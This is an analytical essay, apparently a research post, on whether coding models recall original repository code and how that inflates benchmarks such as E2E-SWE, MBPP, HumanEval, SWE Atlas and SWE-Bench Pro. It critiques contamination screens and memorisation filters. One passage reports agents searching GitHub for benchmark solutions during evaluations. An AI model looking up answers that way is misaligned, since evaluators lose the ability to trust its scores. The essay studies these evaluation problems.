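The 9.6-point gap is also very uncertain because it depends on only 25 flagged tasks. If each task counts as one independent attempt, its standard error is about 9.3 points and its 95% range is roughly −9 to +28 points, so the data are consistent with both no benefit from recall and a large one. Adding the results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would reduce this uncertainty less than it seems, because all three models come from Anthropic and may well have memorised many of the same repositories.

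The 50% threshold can also miss recall that decides whether a model passes. Suppose a model writes 3,000 lines, of which 300 are a parser recalled from the original project. The solution's containment might be only about 10%, yet the parser could be the hardest part of the task and the reason the model passed. The comparison would put this task in the group without high overlap, which would raise that group's pass rate and make the benefit of recall look smaller.

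Publishing each task's containment and result would let researchers look for a steady relationship between the two instead of relying on one cut-off. They would still need to know whether the tasks with more overlap were easier to begin with.

### Are the flagged tasks easier?

Models are most likely to memorise well-known repositories, and these may also be easier to rebuild. A popular library often implements a familiar format or follows common conventions, so a model would have an advantage even if it remembered none of the code. In that case, recall would explain less of the higher pass rate on flagged tasks than it appears to.

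The flagged tasks could also be harder than the others. Suppose Fable 5 would have passed 35% of its 30 flagged tasks without recall, and recall raised this to 65%. Its pass rate would then be about the same on flagged and other tasks, as Ding and colleagues found, but recall would still have added nearly 5 points to its overall score.

The results of models that didn't copy could help distinguish these cases. If GPT-5.6 Sol also did about 10 points better on the 25 tasks flagged for Opus 5, the tasks are probably just easier. If it did worse on them, recall probably helped Opus 5 by more than 9.6 points. Ding and colleagues ran every model on every task, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

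Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) made a similar comparison for an earlier generation of models in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two public training datasets for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The datasets were StarCoderData, used to train StarCoderBase, and the Pile, used to train CodeGen-NL and Pythia.

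"Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models" searched two training corpora, the Pile and StarCoderData, for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval problems. For each solution, it found the 500 passages with the smallest edit distance, then compared them with the solution again using a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. It counted a solution as seen if either measure gave a perfect score. By this standard, StarCoderData contained 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions. The Pile contained 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions.

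Removing the seen problems lowered every model's score.

| Model | MBPP, all problems | MBPP, seen problems removed | HumanEval, all problems | HumanEval, seen problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 41.6% | 33.8% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | 19.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 17.8% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

These drops alone don't show that exposure helped, since short and easy solutions are also the most likely to appear in a large dataset. Riddell and colleagues therefore checked how a model trained on the other dataset performed on the same problems. This comparison works for MBPP because only two of its solutions were in both datasets.

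| MBPP problems | StarCoderBase 15.5B | CodeGen-NL 16B |
|---|---|---|
| 104 with solutions in StarCoderData | 71.2% | 11.5% |
| The other 396 | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| 18 with solutions in the Pile | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| The other 482 | 41.1% | 18.5% |

StarCoderBase solved the 104 problems in StarCoderData about twice as often as the other problems, while CodeGen-NL solved them about half as often as the other problems. The 104 problems were evidently not easier in general, so exposure is the best explanation for StarCoderBase's higher solve rate on them. Exposure would account for roughly 8 of the model's 41.6 points.

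The 18 problems in the Pile give a more mixed result. CodeGen-NL did 31.5 points better on them than on the rest, but StarCoderBase also did 14.5 points better, although it had seen only two of their solutions. These problems seem somewhat easier, but a simple comparison of seen and unseen problems would have attributed all 31.5 points to exposure.

The method fails on HumanEval because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in StarCoderData. Most current models have the same problem because their developers train them on much of the same public code. Comparing models by how much they copied, as with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is more practical than looking for one that has never seen the repositories.

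A match in the training data also doesn't mean that a model saw the benchmark's own solution. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the solution compares the length of the list with the length of the set made from it. The closest match in StarCoderData has the same structure but belongs to a function about graphs. Knowing how to make this comparison would help a model with many unseen problems too, so some of the measured benefit from such matches doesn't inflate the score.

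A model can also fail a problem when its training data contains the solution. Another problem asks for "the closest smaller number than n", for which the solution is `N - 1`. StarCoderBase's training data included similar code at least ten times, but the model wrote a function that usually rounds down to a multiple of ten. Riddell and colleagues suggest that such simple code is hard to connect with any particular description.

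Exposure probably helped StarCoderBase more than recall helped Opus 5, because StarCoderBase solved only a third of the problems it hadn't seen and so had much more room to improve. MBPP solutions are also only a few lines long, so recalling one usually completes the task, whereas an E2E-SWE project can fail because of a single error in thousands of lines.

### Tests that require unstated details

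Recall is especially useful when the tests check something that the task description leaves out. OpenAI reports evidence that models that saw SWE-bench Verified problems in training are more likely to solve them, and attributes this to the extra information they have about underspecified tests. One example is the function name `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention.

When a task description leaves out requirements, recalling the original code can turn almost certain failure into success, so a few such tasks can inflate a benchmark score a lot. If the description states every requirement, a capable model may pass without recall, and remembering the original will mostly save it time.

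Ding and colleagues designed E2E-SWE to avoid unstated requirements. Engineers wrote the tests first, then a specification that covered them. A language-model reviewer also compared the specification with the tests without access to the original repository, so it was in much the same position as a model that remembers nothing about the project.

They later had Claude Opus 5 examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failure to the task. In 16 of these (2.2% of all attempts), the project would have passed without the faulty tests. This count excludes cases where a model passed a test by remembering a detail the task didn't state. But other models would tend to fail the same test, so such tests are probably rare.

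They also ran the 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 104 Python projects. The models again worked offline from a written specification, but this benchmark grades them with the original project's tests. These tests may depend on private helper functions or other internal details that a correct new version wouldn't need.

Every model scored lower on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE, although its projects are smaller, and the order changed considerably.

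| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench | E2E-SWE tasks above 50% containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 13.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 8.7% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% | 0 |

The five models that had any high-overlap task on E2E-SWE are also the top five on NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol came third on E2E-SWE but last of all 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench. One would expect this if models that recall the original code do better on tests written for it.

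Ding and colleagues don't make this connection, though they suspect that underspecified requirements and overly strict tests keep the scores low. The evidence for a benefit from recall is only suggestive. Each model had one run, fifth and sixth place differ by a single task, and four of the top five models are from the same company. The paper also doesn't report overlap on NL2Repo-Bench. Measuring it would show whether the Claude models and Kimi K3 copied more on the tasks they passed.

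Recall may also help on SWE-Bench Pro. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 789 attempts at its tasks in which, 24% of the time, the hidden tests rejected patches that the auditors considered reasonable.

### What an average can hide

Even a benchmark with low average overlap may have some tasks that models solve from memory. Raghavendra and colleagues screened passing SWE Atlas solutions and concluded that the models wrote them independently. The mean Jaccard similarity with the gold patches was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 on refactoring, and between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on test writing.

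They report no cluster of near-copies, but they publish only averages, which can't show whether one exists. Opus 4.6 passed about 75 of its 210 refactoring attempts. If 18 of those 75 patches, nearly a quarter, were exact copies and the other 57 had the same average as GPT-5.4's patches, the overall mean would still be about 0.51.

They also describe a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 to 0.51 as sharing a third to half of the added lines with the gold patch. This understates the overlap, because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across both patches. Two patches of 100 lines each share about 52 lines at a similarity of 0.35 and about 68 at 0.51.

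Much of this overlap may have causes other than recall, though. Refactoring often means moving existing code to another file, where it counts as added lines in both the model's patch and the gold patch. In 64% of the tasks, the instructions also specify the new code's interface. Before comparing the patches, a screen could remove lines that were already in the repository.

The test-writing result is much better evidence against widespread copying. With a mean of 0.11, at most 11% of the solutions can be exact copies, and only if all the others share no lines with the reference tests. Partial copies are still possible.

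Raghavendra and colleagues also checked whether agents had looked up the solutions, since the set-up required internet access. They found that two OpenAI models had searched for files on GitHub in four of 210 attempts. All four attempts failed, so these searches didn't raise the scores.

A histogram of the similarity scores would show any group of copied patches, and the share of passing solutions that score above 0.9 would be useful to report alongside the mean. Someone could then check the few most similar patches for distinctive comments or names.

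### Scores without the flagged problems

Anthropic describes a more thorough check in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every generated patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it. Anthropic's instructions were to look for signs such as distinctive comments and to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged patches that copied many of the original comments.

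If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorised and removed it for every model, which kept the problem set the same across models. Anthropic also repeated the scoring with stricter and looser thresholds, so the result didn't depend on a single cut-off.

The headline scores include all the problems.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead |
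|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

At a probability threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement over earlier models, and adds that the new model also did better on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data.

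This is good evidence that most of the lead is real, but weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because memorisation could inflate both models' scores and leave the lead much the same. The filter also depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models, and it will miss memorised solutions that look different from the gold patch.

The flagged problems were harder than average for the older models. When Anthropic loosened the filter and added these problems back, the pass rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly the same. This is surprising at first, because a correct patch is more likely to resemble the gold patch, so one would expect the filter to flag problems that models tend to solve.

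Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems, though it may also just be better at them. A model can have the same pass rate on flagged and other problems even if recall helped it, so Fable 5's 0.6-point gap between the two on E2E-SWE is not good evidence that recall had no effect there.

Some flagged problems involve recall that didn't affect the result. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the original patch, whose helper functions it reproduced exactly. Counting this as a failure would be wrong if the earlier solution already passed. An auditor that read the whole record of an attempt, not just the final patch, could distinguish such cases from those where the model started from recalled code.

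Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but did not say which problems were flagged or give a score without them. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, quotes the release note, which says only that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without the flagged problems. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken when they write that Anthropic leaves these problems out of its headline scores for Opus 4.7.

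ddxgz objects that people will compare this figure with the 58.6% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored, and calls the difference "NOT real". That goes too far, since some or all of the 5.7-point lead may survive the filter. But Anthropic's check compared Opus 4.7 only with its own earlier model, and can't show how the two companies' models would compare. If Anthropic published the list of flagged problems, anyone with GPT-5.5's results for each problem could score both models on the rest.
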